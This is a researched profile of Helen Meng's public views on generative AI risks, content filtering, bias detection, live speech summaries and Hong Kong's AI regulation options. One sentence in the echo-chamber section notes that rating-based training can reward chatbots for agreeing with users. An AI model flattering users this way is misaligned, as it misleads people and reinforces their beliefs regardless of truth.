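# Helen Meng's public views on generative AI and AI governance

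## Helen Meng's career and the record of her public statements

Helen Meng Mei-ling is an engineer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) who works on speech and language technology, which lets machines recognise, translate, analyse and produce human speech. She is the founding director of a government-funded AI research centre in Hong Kong. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and conference organisers in Hong Kong and mainland China have asked her about the risks of AI, its regulation and what schools should teach, and she has advised the Hong Kong government on digital talent.

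### From speech technology to ChatGPT

Meng earned her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Helen Meng*. She returned to Hong Kong in the 1990s and joined CUHK in 1998. She became the first female professor in its Department of Systems Engineering and Engineering Management, according to *News*, the bulletin of CPII, the centre she directs. Integral Conversation's short biography *Helen Meng* records that she founded a joint laboratory with Microsoft in 2005 and chaired the department from 2012 to 2018.

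Much of her research has been for people who find speech difficult. In 2019 her team won the Hong Kong Research Grants Council's first theme-based grant for AI, for software that screens for dementia by analysing how people talk. Her group also works on reconstructing the unclear speech of patients with motor impairments and on assessing language learners' pronunciation. "Communication by speech and language is quintessentially human," she told the CUHK Bulletin (2023), a university magazine. In the same profile, she argued that partly automating screening and diagnosis would free trained staff for the patients who really need them. She also spoke of "technological equity", apparently meaning tools adapted to the culture and usage of the people around her. Few such tools existed for Cantonese speakers.

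Meng was speaking to lay audiences about AI before ChatGPT was released. In a lecture series for the university's 55th anniversary, she addressed about 200 people on AI for learning and well-being. According to CUHK, she discussed whether AI will threaten the future of mankind, as it does in science fiction films. CUHK's report doesn't give her answer, so the lecture is evidence only of her interest in the question. In mid-February 2023, at a forum listed in CPII's *Town Hall Meeting Series*, her subject was still spoken language technology, but by May it was ChatGPT.

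Meng directs the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence (CPII). CUHK set it up in 2020 under InnoHK, a Hong Kong government scheme that funds research laboratories, and held the launch ceremony on 25 May 2022, according to CUHK (2022). Its staff work at the Hong Kong Science Park on computer vision, speech and language technology, and AI for design and manufacturing.

Meng builds and supplies generative AI through CPII, which gives her practical knowledge of the technology and a stake in the public's acceptance of it. According to CPII (2025), the centre's Meeting Assistant transcribes speech in Cantonese, English or Mandarin, even when the speaker switches between the three, then corrects recognition errors, adds punctuation and translates Cantonese into English. A generative model then condenses the transcript into bullet points once a minute. The public broadcaster RTHK has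 shown these summaries on screen during the Financial Secretary's budget speech and the Chief Executive's policy address.

She still held the CPII post in March 2026. On 11 March she signed a research contract with Corvinus University of Budapest, and both universities' announcements call her the centre's director: CUHK's *InnoHK CPII and Corvinus University of Budapest sign contract to launch Hungarian-funded* (2026) and Corvinus's *Corvinus launches joint research with one of Asia's leading universities* (2026). Hang Lung Mathematics Awards' *The AI Odyssey*, a notice for an event in August 2026, gives only her professorship. This is a poor reason to think she has left, because the announcement for a June 2024 event in the same series also omitted CPII, and she was certainly running it then.

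### Generative AI, language models and governance

Generative AI produces new text, images, speech or other content in response to a request. Conversational AI interacts with people in natural language, and ChatGPT does both. The advance abstract for one of Meng's talks, HKSTP's *Conversational AI, Generative AI, ChatGPT, GPTx and our Future* (2023), classes ChatGPT as generative AI and distinguishes generative AI from conversational AI.

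A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, PCPD (2023), listed drafting documents and responding to enquiries among the uses of chatbots built on these models.

AI governance means the laws, guidelines, institutions and professional practices that steer how AI is built and used. Besides regulation such as statutes, it includes a university's rule about chatbots in coursework and an engineer's habit of testing a model for bias before release.

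### Who wrote her remarks down

Meng has spoken publicly about AI about ten times since May 2023, not counting events she only moderated. Very little of what she said survives in her own words. The record is usually a sentence or two written by someone else, and its value depends a good deal on who wrote it.

Most of the record of Meng's public statements comes from organisations close to her: CPII and a CUHK data-analytics centre that she founded in 2013, whose web page is CUHK's *News and Press Releases*. Writers this close to her are unlikely to attribute to her a view she rejects, and they are reliable on the date, occasion and gist of her statements, but much less reliable on her wording. CPII published two English summaries of her May 2023 interview with Phoenix TV, a Chinese-language broadcaster. In CPII's *Phoenix TV Interview* (2023), people in an echo chamber encounter only "information"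 that reinforces their own; in CPII's *Ming Pao News*, it is "information and knowledge". The data-analytics centre lists the interview under a Chinese title that translates as "information cocoon", a related but different metaphor. It would be unwise to rest an argument on any of these phrases being Meng's own.

Publicity of this kind also omits much of what Meng said. CPII's *Conversational AI, Generative AI, ChatGPT, GPTx and our Future* (2023) reports that she pointed out "hidden crises" in the answers of generative AI but does not name any. CPII's *Town Hall Meeting Series* (2023) gives the title of her keynote at a town hall meeting the next day and lists the organisers. A press release from one of those organisers, Hong Kong Computer Society's *Town Hall Meeting 系列* (2023), adds that more than 500 people took part, in person and online. Neither reports what she said in the keynote.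 CPII's *Ming Pao News* (2023) gives slightly more detail about her *Ming Pao* interview on regulation, paraphrasing a recommendation.

One entry on the data-analytics centre's page mistakenly puts her 1998 appointment at HKU, a different university. Many of the page's entries have no date.

China Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported Meng's speech at a World Internet Conference workshop in April 2025. The photograph in the report came from the conference's own website, and a companion article, China Daily's *Workshop on AI governance and sustainable development held in HK* (2025), credits that website for its text as well. Both articles are therefore best read as the organiser's version of its own event. An organiser has reason to keep remarks that suit the theme and drop any that don't, so the report is decent evidence that Meng made the points in it, but not that she had no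 reservations. It is still unusually valuable because it gives two of her sentences in quotation marks. The companion article also says that "participants" wanted closer international collaboration, but Meng was one of thirteen named speakers, so this can't be treated as a statement by her.

CUHK's announcement of the Corvinus contract attributes two paraphrased sentences to Meng, on AI's lack of interpretability and on how the project will address it. The next sentence, about AI that is "more precise, explainable and provable", is not attributed to anyone. Corvinus reprinted all three word for word. A Hong Kong newspaper item, The Standard's *CUHK and Corvinus University launch Hungarian funded project to advance trustworthy AI*, then dropped the first two and attributed the third to Meng. She may well have said it, but the three publications share one underlying paraphrase, so they don't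 independently confirm that she did.

Biographies are reliable for degrees, posts and prizes, but they can be out of date. The World Economic Forum page, which has a 2025 copyright line, still describes her as "immediate past" chair of a department she stopped chairing in 2018. Government pages and membership lists establish that she held a position, such as her seat on the Digital Economy Development Committee (DEDC), a government advisory body, but not what advice she gave. The page for her centre on the government's InnoHK site, *Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence*, names her but is undated, so it doesn't establish whether she is still the director.

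### Her public appearances since May 2023

| Date | Venue | Her role | Subject | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | Seminar, Hong Kong Science Park | Speaker | AI technologies and the future of work | Advance abstract (HKSTP); own centre's summary (CPII) |
| 9 May 2023 | ChatGPT town hall, Cyberport | Keynote speaker | Same title as the day before | Own centre's notice (CPII); organisers' release (Hong Kong Computer Society) |
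| 9 May 2023 | Phoenix TV | Interviewee | Risks of generative AI | Own centre's summaries (CPII) |
| 11 July 2023 | *Ming Pao* | Interviewee | Regulation | Own centre's summary (CPII) |
| 2023 | University magazine | Interviewee | Speech technology and health care | Profile with direct quotations (CUHK Bulletin) |
| 7 March 2024 | Goldman Sachs "In the Lead" forum, Hong Kong | Panellist | Uses and supervision of AI | Own centres' summaries (CPII, CUHK) |
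| 4 June 2024 | Asia Society Hong Kong Center | Moderator | Benefits and dangers of AI | Advance notice (CUHK) |
| 2024 | Hong Kong International Computer Conference | Keynote speaker, panel moderator | Responsible AI in education and research | Own centre's list (CUHK) |
| Undated, probably 2024 | AI and Creativity Conference, Shenzhen | Speaker, panel moderator | Same talk title | Own centre's list (CUHK) |
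| October 2024 | Lecture by Yi Zeng, CUHK and CPII | Moderator | Ethical AI | Invitation (CPII) |
| 12 November 2024 | Greater Bay Area Science Forum | Speaker | Her centre's projects | Own centre's notice (CPII) |
| 14 April 2025 | World Internet Conference workshop, Hong Kong | Speaker | Education and AI governance | Organiser's report in state media, with a direct quotation (China Daily) |
| 11 March 2026 | Contract signing, CPII | Signatory | Trustworthiness of AI | University press release (CUHK) |
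| 28 August 2026 | Asia Society Hong Kong Center | Moderator | AI research, AI safety, the US and China | Advance notice (Hang Lung Mathematics Awards) |

No remarks by Meng from late 2025 have been found, and her only published remarks from 2026 are from the contract signing. Her data-analytics centre lists, without dates, interviews with *Nature* on rebuilding impaired speech and with the Hong Kong Federation of Youth Groups on AI and learning. CUHK says she was at an AI conference it held with Corvinus in autumn 2024, but no remarks of hers from it are known.

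### The events she moderated

On 4 June 2024 Meng moderated "The Good, Bad and Beautiful of Artificial Intelligence" at the Asia Society's Hong Kong centre. The guests were Harry Shum, council chairman of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Antoine Blondeau, co-founder of Alpha Intelligence Capital, an investor in OpenAI. The Hang Lung Mathematics Awards organised the event for their twentieth anniversary. The announcement, reproduced on the page of Meng's own centre at CUHK, compares AI to the nineteenth-century American West, a "Wild West" in need of guided navigation. This promotional text appears close to her name and could be mistaken for Meng's own words, but nothing connects her with the wording.

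In October 2024 Meng moderated a lecture entitled "Building Brain-inspired Ethical AI for Human-AI Symbiosis" by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who directs a research centre on AI ethics and governance. CUHK and CPII organised the lecture themselves as part of a series on AI ethics and governance, which suggests that the centre Meng directs considered the subject worth a series and Zeng worth hearing. Meng and Zeng were also both listed as speakers at the World Internet Conference workshop the following April. Neither event shows that the two agree, or that Meng thinks ethical AI should be modelled on the brain or expects humans and AI to live in symbiosis.

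The conversation with Ya-Qin Zhang was set for Friday 28 August 2026, again at the Asia Society. Zhang spent sixteen years at Microsoft and six as president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and later led AI industry research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to an advance notice from Hang Lung Mathematics Awards, he and Meng were to discuss AI in frontier research, the challenges of AI safety and the AI landscape in the United States and China. No account of the discussion is known.

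Filling the gaps in Meng's record with these guests' opinions would be a mistake. A moderator may ask questions whose premises she doesn't accept, and may politely let pass answers she would dispute in a talk of her own. Counting the guests' opinions as hers would also attribute to her the views of both an investor in OpenAI in June and a scholar of AI ethics in October, even if those views conflict. If a recording of the Zhang conversation turned up, Meng's own questions and asides would be evidence of what interests her, and perhaps of what worries her, but Zhang's answers about safety or China would be evidence only of Zhang's views.

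## The risks of generative AI and responsible deployment

Most of Meng's recorded warnings about generative AI come from two days in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. On 8 May she spoke at a seminar at the Hong Kong Science Park about AI and the future of work. According to CPII, she urged people to be aware of how they use AI, pointed to "hidden crises" in its answers and suggested remedies, including work already under way to filter out "risky input and responses". On 9 May she gave a keynote at a ChatGPT town hall at Cyberport, a technology business park, and then an interview to Phoenix TV. She may well have repeated her warnings in the keynote, which had the same title as the seminar.

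"Hidden crises" most naturally suggests false answers. A language model generates likely text, which can be untrue. A chatbot may give the wrong date for a Budget speech as fluently as the right one, so the user has no warning. Meng probably also had harmful content in mind, such as instructions for making a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group, because the only remedy CPII mentions is filtering. Filters usually target dangerous or offensive content, not factual errors. This reading is a guess based on one sentence of someone else's summary.

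Slides from the Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office, *平衡人工智能安全與創新* ("Balancing AI safety and innovation", 2025), list the risks of AI as accuracy, responsibility and obligations, information security, intellectual property, and the security of private and confidential data. The list includes intellectual property, which Meng discussed on Phoenix TV, but not echo chambers, her other subject there.

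### Echo chambers

Meng told Phoenix TV, in CPII's paraphrase, that the rapid development of generative AI might lead to echo chambers, where people see only information that reinforces what they already believe. This can happen even when the information is accurate. For example, a resident who dislikes a plan to reclaim land from the harbour might ask a chatbot for reasons to oppose it, get five accurate ones, and never see the case for the plan. Misinformation is a separate problem, since a chatbot that gives her the wrong date for the Budget speech misinforms her without shutting out any opinion.

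CPII's summary doesn't explain how generative AI would have this effect. The usual complaint about social media feeds is personalisation, where a system adapts content to what it has stored about a user, but the summary doesn't mention it. The wording of a question can also steer the answer, as in the harbour example. And developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for agreeing with the user.

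There is a decent case against the claim, though it doesn't settle what people actually do. A chatbot user can ask for the other side of an argument and have it in seconds, which is harder with a feed that somebody else's software selects, but someone content with her opinions may never ask. And if millions of people put the same question to the same model, many will get much the same answer, which might make opinion too uniform, nearly the opposite of dividing people into separate chambers.

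Chinese-language conversations provide some indirect evidence on this. As a check on its controlled experiments, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) analysed conversations between real users and GPT-based chatbots. The chatbots' replies showed significantly more solidarity with the in-group, the "us" of a text, and more hostility to the out-group, "them", than the users' own messages did. This gives Meng's worry some support, because a reply that strengthens a user's group loyalties could also reinforce their beliefs. Strictly, though, this is amplification rather than an echo, since the replies went beyond what users had written. A reply may also be more hostile than the request because the user asked for a hostile speech. The paper calls this evidence exploratory, and it doesn't measure whether users encountered fewer opposing views. Measuring that would require comparing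 what people read before and after they started using a chatbot, ideally alongside similar people who hadn't.

### Copyright and plagiarism

Meng also told Phoenix TV that the "database" of conversational AI is massive, that some of it may be under copyright and that users should beware of plagiarism. By "database" she presumably meant training data, the text a model learns from, although the word better describes the stores of documents that some chatbots search before they answer.

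Copyright infringement is the legal wrong of using protected material without permission or a legal exception. Plagiarism is a form of dishonesty in which someone presents another person's words or ideas as their own. A website that credits a living novelist but posts her new book without permission infringes copyright and does not plagiarise. A student who hands in a Tang dynasty poem as his own work plagiarises, but the poem is out of copyright because the poet died over a thousand years ago.

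The warning, as CPII reports it, moves quickly from copyright infringement to plagiarism. Developers choose the training data and must answer for whether copying it was lawful, while users are responsible for plagiarism. The two problems are connected because a model can reproduce passages of its training data almost word for word. Users can't easily tell when this happens, so they may copy a writer they have never read. Licensing all the training data wouldn't stop a user from passing off a chatbot's essay as their own, and a user who credits the chatbot may still be publishing a copyrighted passage.

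Hong Kong's universities set honesty rules for using AI. The University of Hong Kong and Hong Kong Baptist University accepted AI tools in coursework but said presenting the output as original would be plagiarism, according to The Standard's *Journal helps address fears over ChatGPT*. CUHK said students would need permission to use the tools for assignments. *Scientist-turned-CUHK president puts independent thinking at heart of AI education* (Bahk, 2026), which draws on an interview with the university's president, reports that CUHK now sorts its courses by whether they require AI, permit it with disclosure or prohibit it. The same chatbot paragraph can therefore be acceptable in one CUHK course and misconduct in another, although its copyright status doesn't change.

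### Agents, general intelligence and loss of control

The dangers Meng described in 2023 all come from what a chatbot writes. She has no known public statements on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or running software. Nor are any known on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, or on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The nearest thing is the conversation with Ya-Qin Zhang that she was to moderate, since Hang Lung Mathematics Awards had put AI safety on the programme. Her silence is poor evidence of whether these risks worry her.

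### Filtering and its two kinds of error

Input filtering checks a user's request before the model answers it. Output filtering checks the answer before the user sees it, because an innocent request can still produce a harmful answer. Typically, a second model called a classifier scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer.

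Such a filter can block harmless content or miss harmful content. It may block a nurse's question about the fatal dose of a painkiller and allow one from a poisoner who says he is writing a novel. Lowering the threshold for blocking stops more harmful questions, but also more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better classifier.

Meng co-authored the paper behind one such classifier, a detector of offensive Chinese text. thu-coai, a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published the detector on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the group's three examples, it labels a personal insult and a racist generalisation about Black people as offensive, and a sentence praising Black people as not offensive. A filter that blocked every mention of Black people would have wrongly blocked the last sentence. The detector correctly classifies 82.75% of the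 texts in its test set.

An error rate like that would be a serious problem in a chatbot, where most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 messages in 10,000 are harmful, and a filter misjudges 17% of the harmful ones and 17% of the harmless ones. It catches 83 harmful messages but also blocks 1,683 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 95 of every 100 messages it blocks are harmless. No chatbot is known to use this detector, but every filter has the same problem when harmful messages are rare.

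Performance can also drop outside the test set. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) report in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* that detectors of offensive Chinese comments perform worse when used across different social media platforms. They propose starting with a model trained on COLD, the dataset from the paper Meng co-wrote, and concentrating on examples that are hard to classify.

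Filtering of this kind does very little to address the two dangers Meng raised on Phoenix TV. A one-sided argument or an unattributed paragraph is usually harmless by itself, and the classifier has no information about what else the user reads or whose name will go on the essay.

### The bias-detection tool

In April 2025 Meng described her team's work on the data developers use to build AI. According to China Daily, she told the World Internet Conference workshop that the team had established a data governance system covering the full cycle of AI development. Data governance usually means rules for how an organisation collects, stores, uses and deletes data, but the newspaper gives no details of the team's system. She also described a tool, built jointly with Tsinghua University, that analyses potential bias in "unstructured data such as social media", meaning data that isn't arranged in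 rows and columns. The tool was getting more than 400 downloads a month.

China Daily doesn't name the tool. One candidate is the offensive-language detector, a ready-made model that anyone can download. But detecting offensive language is different from detecting bias, since a biased statement such as "women are naturally suited to nursing" can be polite. Another candidate is the work in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which Meng co-wrote with researchers from Tsinghua and the technology company Huawei. Its subject is closer to her description, though it is about bias in conversational systems. No source connects either project with her speech, and she may have meant a different one.

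People or their programs downloaded the tool four hundred times a month. Scripts sometimes download a fresh copy every time they run, so one busy laboratory could account for much of the total. The count doesn't show whether the tool found any bias, whether its findings were right, or whether anyone changed a dataset because of them. An error rate on data new to the tool would be far more useful.

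### Live summaries on RTHK

The best practical test of responsible deployment in Meng's record is the Meeting Assistant, software from her own centre, CPII, that has summarised government speeches on live television. CUHK's *CPII Meeting Assistant Speech to Summary* names her as its principal investigator. CPII and RTHK signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2024, according to CPII's *Media coverage* (2025). The channel RTHK 32 then used the software for that year's Budget speech and the press conference after it, the Chief Executive's Policy Address in October, and the Budget speech of February 2025. These speeches announce taxes and public spending, so a wrong bullet point could mislead viewers about decisions that affect them.

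Errors can first enter at speech recognition, because some Cantonese words differ only in tone. "Buy" and "sell", for example, are both *maai*, and confusing them would matter in a speech about land sales. Names and rare words are also prone to error, so the system uses a list of "hotwords" that its operators can update.

The automatic correction that follows can also introduce errors. Such software generally favours the likelier wording, so it may replace the unusual but correct name of a new scheme with a common phrase. Cantonese verbs don't have to mark tense and speakers often leave out the subject, so software translating into English may have to guess whether the government has spent the money or is going to.

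Last, the generative model that writes each minute's bullet points has to leave things out, sometimes including a condition. For example, it might write that the government will build a road when the speaker said the government would build it if legislators approved the money. If the speaker states the condition just after the minute ends, the bullet point without it may already be on the screen. A generative model can also add something that nobody said.

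An early mistake can persist through all the later steps, because the model generates its summary from the transcript rather than the audio. If the recogniser transcribes "buy" as "sell", the result may be a fluent sentence with no sign of the error. Viewers who understand Cantonese can compare the bullet points with the speech, but the people who stand to gain most from the service, deaf viewers and those relying on the English, mostly can't.

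Neither CPII's accounts of the broadcasts nor the product descriptions from CUHK and CPII give an accuracy figure or mention anyone checking the bullet points before they appeared, though staff may have done so. In 2023 CPII advertised that the software could translate and subtitle a two-hour film within ten minutes. RTHK's replies to legislators in the Commerce and Economic Development Bureau's 2026–27 budget document, *審核二零二六至二七年度開支預算*, describe the broadcaster's uses of AI, from assisted subtitles to a website chatbot, but don't mention CPII's summaries.

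Figures for other Cantonese systems vary widely. The president of Hong Kong's Legislative Council put the accuracy of its new live captions at about 96%, according to RTHK's *Legco broadcasts to feature 'live' captions this month* (2025). If he meant words, about one word in 25 is wrong before two staff members correct the captions. *An artificial intelligence approach*, a paper on producing meeting minutes automatically, reports a word error rate of 33.81% on a dataset of Cantonese Policy Addresses. That rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript, so the system made roughly one error for every three words. Neither figure shows how accurate CPII's system is, because the software and probably the recordings were different.

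Human checking is feasible. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Meeting Minutes Summary Tool* lets a secretary edit the transcript before a generative model drafts the summary, which can stop a recognition error early. The tool works from uploaded recordings, so its users have more time than a live broadcaster. The Legislative Council's captioning system is a closer comparison. When the council's president announced the captions, they appeared 19 seconds after the words were spoken, and he expected to cut the delay to 15 seconds. A similar delay on RTHK 32 would give an editor time to read the bullet points for a minute of speech, but not to check every figure against what was said.

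## What AI regulation should require, and Hong Kong's choices

Two of Meng's recorded statements deal directly with regulation. In July 2023 she told the newspaper *Ming Pao* where Hong Kong might look for a regulatory model. She was more specific at a Goldman Sachs forum in March 2024, where she listed what regulation should cover.

### Four priorities for regulation

At the forum on 7 March 2024, Meng and Marie Louise Kirk, a senior executive at the bank, discussed uses of AI such as chatbots and medical image interpretation. According to CPII's *In the Lead Forum* (2024), Meng wanted regulation to prioritize transparency in a model's training and output logic, the privacy of personal or confidential training data, bias and fairness in training, and ethical principles in development. CPII introduces this list with "including", so it may be incomplete.

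Transparency about training would require a developer to disclose where the data came from, who labelled it and how the company adjusted the model afterwards. Any company that keeps records can do this, though companies may dislike it. Transparency about output logic is much harder. A large language model computes its answer from billions of numbers, and nobody can yet derive a full explanation from them. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation. Meng is aware of the difficulty, as she raised AI's lack of interpretability at the Corvinus signing in 2026. A rule requiring the complete logic of every answer would exclude nearly all current models, so she presumably had something weaker in mind, such as telling users which documents or factors an answer relied on.

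Personal data is about an identifiable person, but confidential data can also include things like a company's unpublished accounts. Training on either is a problem because the model may reproduce it, as it may copyrighted text. A developer would need a lawful basis for using the data, would have to remove identifying details, and should then test whether the finished model reveals any that remain. CPII's summary mentions only training, but users also type secrets into chatbots. A rule about training data protects those secrets only if the developer trains on its users' conversations.

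Bias here means a systematic error or slant that affects some groups more than others, and fairness is the standard for judging which differences between groups are acceptable. A developer would have to check who is missing from the training data and compare the model's error rates across groups.

The fourth priority is the vaguest, because CPII doesn't name any ethical principles. Most lists of such principles include openness, privacy and fairness, and on that reading the fourth priority largely repeats the other three. It adds something if it also covers whether a person must review the system's decisions, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether anyone should build it at all. A regulator would have to write those duties down before it could fine anyone for breaching them.

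### The priorities applied to medical images

CPII doesn't report how Meng would apply her list to medical images, so none of the conclusions in the following example are hers. Suppose a company uses chest X-rays from two Hong Kong hospitals to build software that looks for lung cancer.

To be transparent about training, the company would name the hospitals, the years and the machines, and describe how doctors confirmed each diagnosis. For the output, it might supply a heat map showing which part of the film influenced the result most. A heat map can reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. If the hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, the model may learn to recognise the machine, and the heat map might highlight a label in the corner. A heat map centred on the lung is less informative, because it doesn't show which feature of the lung influenced the result.

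Privacy would require the company to remove names and identity numbers, and probably exact dates. Fairness would require it to compare how often the software misses cancer in different groups of patients, which conflicts with privacy. If the software misses 45 of 900 cancers in ethnic Chinese patients (5%) and 30 of 100 in South Asian patients (30%), its overall miss rate is 7.5%, which might look respectable. Nobody can discover the 30% rate without knowing which patients are South Asian, and that is sensitive information the hospitals may never have collected. Deleting it from the records would protect privacy, but the software would still miss as many of those patients' cancers.

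The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, has an exception for this problem that lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under safeguards, if no other data will do. A hospital could also keep the records itself and give the company only the error rates, but even those can identify people. If one hospital treated three South Asian women over eighty, a published table of results by age, sex and ethnicity would reveal a good deal about them. Merging small groups solves that, but it hides errors in the groups where they are already hardest to find.

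Correcting the unfairness also raises an ethical question. The company could make the software flag South Asian patients on weaker evidence, which would catch more of their cancers but also send more healthy South Asian patients for biopsies. Collecting more X-rays from South Asian patients would be a better remedy, but it would take more private data from people whose privacy is already at issue. And if an opaque model finds more cancers than one whose reasoning doctors can follow, requiring transparency might lead to more deaths.

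Meng's list, as CPII reports it, doesn't help with these choices, because all four matters are to "be prioritized" without any ranking among them. This is a limited criticism, since she was speaking at a business forum rather than drafting a statute. The trade-offs probably belong in rules for medical devices anyway, where a regulator can weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy. Hong Kong's Department of Health issued a technical reference on AI medical devices two months before the forum, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms and legal practice.

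### Learning from the mainland and the EU

In the *Ming Pao* interview, on 11 July 2023, Meng said Hong Kong could learn from the experiences of mainland China and the EU when writing its own rules on the ethical and responsible use of AI. She also stressed balancing innovation with ethics. Both points come from CPII's paraphrase of the interview. The centre's page mentions a link to the full article, but the link is missing and no copy is known.

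Neither model was complete on that date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, produced its version in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted amendments on 14 June 2023, according to *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, an article from Taiwan's Academia Sinica. The three bodies were still negotiating when Meng spoke. They agreed in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

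The mainland was further along, with binding regulations on recommendation algorithms from 2021 and on synthetic media, including deepfakes, from 2022. For generative AI it had only a draft, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in April 2023. The draft required companies to take steps against discriminatory content, false information and harm to privacy or intellectual property, according to The Star's *No plans to let Hong Kong officials use ChatGPT, minister says* (2023). It also required providers to ensure that AI-generated content reflected socialist values and didn't subvert national power, according to RTHK's *Govt has no plans to use ChatGPT* (2023). The Administration published the final Interim Measures on 13 July, two days after the interview, and they took effect on 15 August, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2024). So the mainland had some "experience"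 of regulating algorithms for Hong Kong to learn from, but very little yet of regulating generative AI.

The Legislative Council's research office compared the two systems (Legislative Council, 2025). Apart from the first row, the table below gives the rules as they stood in February 2025, when Hong Kong's legislators received the comparison.

| | Mainland China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules on 11 July 2023 | April draft; final measures two days away | Competing drafts of the AI Act under negotiation |
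| Form | Separate regulations for areas of most concern | One act covering nearly all uses of AI |
| What makes the rules stricter | A service's power to shape opinion or mobilise society | The risk of the use; for general-purpose models, usually the computing power used in training |
| Main duties | Security assessment before launch, algorithm registration within 10 days after it, periodic review | For high-risk systems: technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, checks on data |
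| AI-generated content | Labels, and verification of users' identities | Machine-readable marks and disclosure, due from August 2026 |
| Fines | Up to RMB100,000 for failing to register | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

More fundamentally, the mainland's rules focus on what a service might spread among the public, while the EU's focus on what people use a system to do. The lung-cancer software would attract little attention under the mainland's generative AI measures, but the EU would probably treat it as high-risk. The mainland is stricter about a chatbot that discusses politics. The EU mainly requires the provider to tell users that they are talking to a machine, while the mainland also holds the provider responsible for the political content of the answers.

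The choice would greatly affect CPII's Meeting Assistant, which produces live summaries of government speeches. On the mainland, these summaries would very likely count as capable of shaping public opinion, so CPII would have to register the algorithm and pass a security assessment. In the EU, they would probably need only a label identifying them as AI-generated. Neither system clearly requires CPII to publish an accuracy figure, which would be more useful to a deaf viewer than a label.

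Her advice doesn't specify which model Hong Kong should follow where the two differ, or whether the city should pass a law or issue guidelines. "Learn from" may not mean "copy", since a government can also learn from another's mistakes. Hong Kong might, for instance, adopt the mainland's algorithm registration but not its requirement about socialist values, and CPII's summary doesn't show whether Meng would approve of that.

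The call for balance doesn't settle the question either. Almost everyone in this debate wants balance, but they disagree about how much innovation to give up for how much protection. The EU and mainland approaches both have drawbacks. The Legislative Council's paper cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €31 billion over five years, and reports that some developers had held back advanced AI models from the EU. On the mainland, authorities suspended some services in 2024 for failing to monitor AI-generated content or register algorithms. Someone who favours balance could find either approach acceptable, or neither.

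### Two lawmakers on when and how to regulate

Duncan Chiu, then the lawmaker for the information technology sector, was more cautious. In 2023 he told the *South China Morning Post* that the authorities should watch how ChatGPT developed before considering legislation. Liu and Yau's *So fast, so good* quoted him as saying, "We should not do something prematurely." In the same article, Ronick Chan, the lawmaker for finance, saw no need to regulate ChatGPT in banking.

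Chiu's advice on timing is compatible with Meng's advice on where to look for ideas, because a government can study foreign rules for two years without passing any of its own. But Meng treated developing regulations and policies as the current task, while Chiu wanted to build up expertise and research talent first. He had a decent argument for waiting while both foreign models were unfinished. That argument is weaker now that Hong Kong can see what the finished rules require.

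William Wong, a lawmaker and systems engineering professor at CUHK, is closer to Meng. RTHK (2025) paraphrased him as arguing in February 2025 that AI needs a transparent and innovative environment and that the industry needs proper regulation to prevent misuse. He said applying AI is high-risk because "you... leave everything to a machine", and asked, "What happens if it misbehaves?" Wong was discussing an international declaration that Britain and the United States had just declined to sign at a summit in Paris. The openness he described was largely between developers and governments, which would share information, reach a consensus and write guidelines. Transparency in Meng's sense concerns the model itself. A company could share its safety research with competitors and still refuse to tell a patient why its software had flagged her X-ray.

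The idea of studying the mainland and the EU had come up in Hong Kong before Meng raised it. On 31 May 2023, six weeks before her interview, a legislator asked the Hong Kong Government whether it would compare the mainland's rules with those of places such as the EU and Japan. In April, the technology minister, Sun Dong, had said the government was paying close attention to Beijing's draft. Meng has held government advisory posts, but no source shows that she influenced Hong Kong's AI rules.

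### Hong Kong's rules up to December 2026

Hong Kong has no general AI law. Its main documents on AI are the Ethical AI Framework of 2021 and the Generative AI Technical and Application Guideline of April 2025. The government last updated both in December 2025, when the guideline reached version 1.1. The framework sets out how to identify and manage the risks of an AI project. Under the guideline, service providers are responsible for keeping illegal or inappropriate content out of their systems' output, and should make the systems traceable and auditable. Users should exercise their own judgement. In 2024, the privacy commissioner published a separate framework for protecting personal data.

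These documents are voluntary, and the government relies on existing law to deal with actual harm. In March 2026 the lawmaker Sunny Tan asked whether officials had assessed how well the framework and guideline prevented chatbots from inducing suicide or crime. *LCQ13*, the Hong Kong Government's reply, describes both documents but gives no assessment. It also says that most existing laws apply online "in principle", and that overseas companies "may refer to" the guidelines.

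Existing law covers Meng's four priorities unevenly. Privacy has the strongest protection, because the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance applies to any AI that collects or uses personal data. Hong Kong also has anti-discrimination laws, but according to the Legislative Council's paper, they may be unable to handle biased AI, such as a recruitment tool that has learned from past hiring to prefer men. Transparency depends mostly on guidelines. The government consulted the public on it in 2024 as part of a review of copyright law, and concluded in February 2025 that it should not be dealt with through copyright law alone. Ethical principles are left to the voluntary framework.

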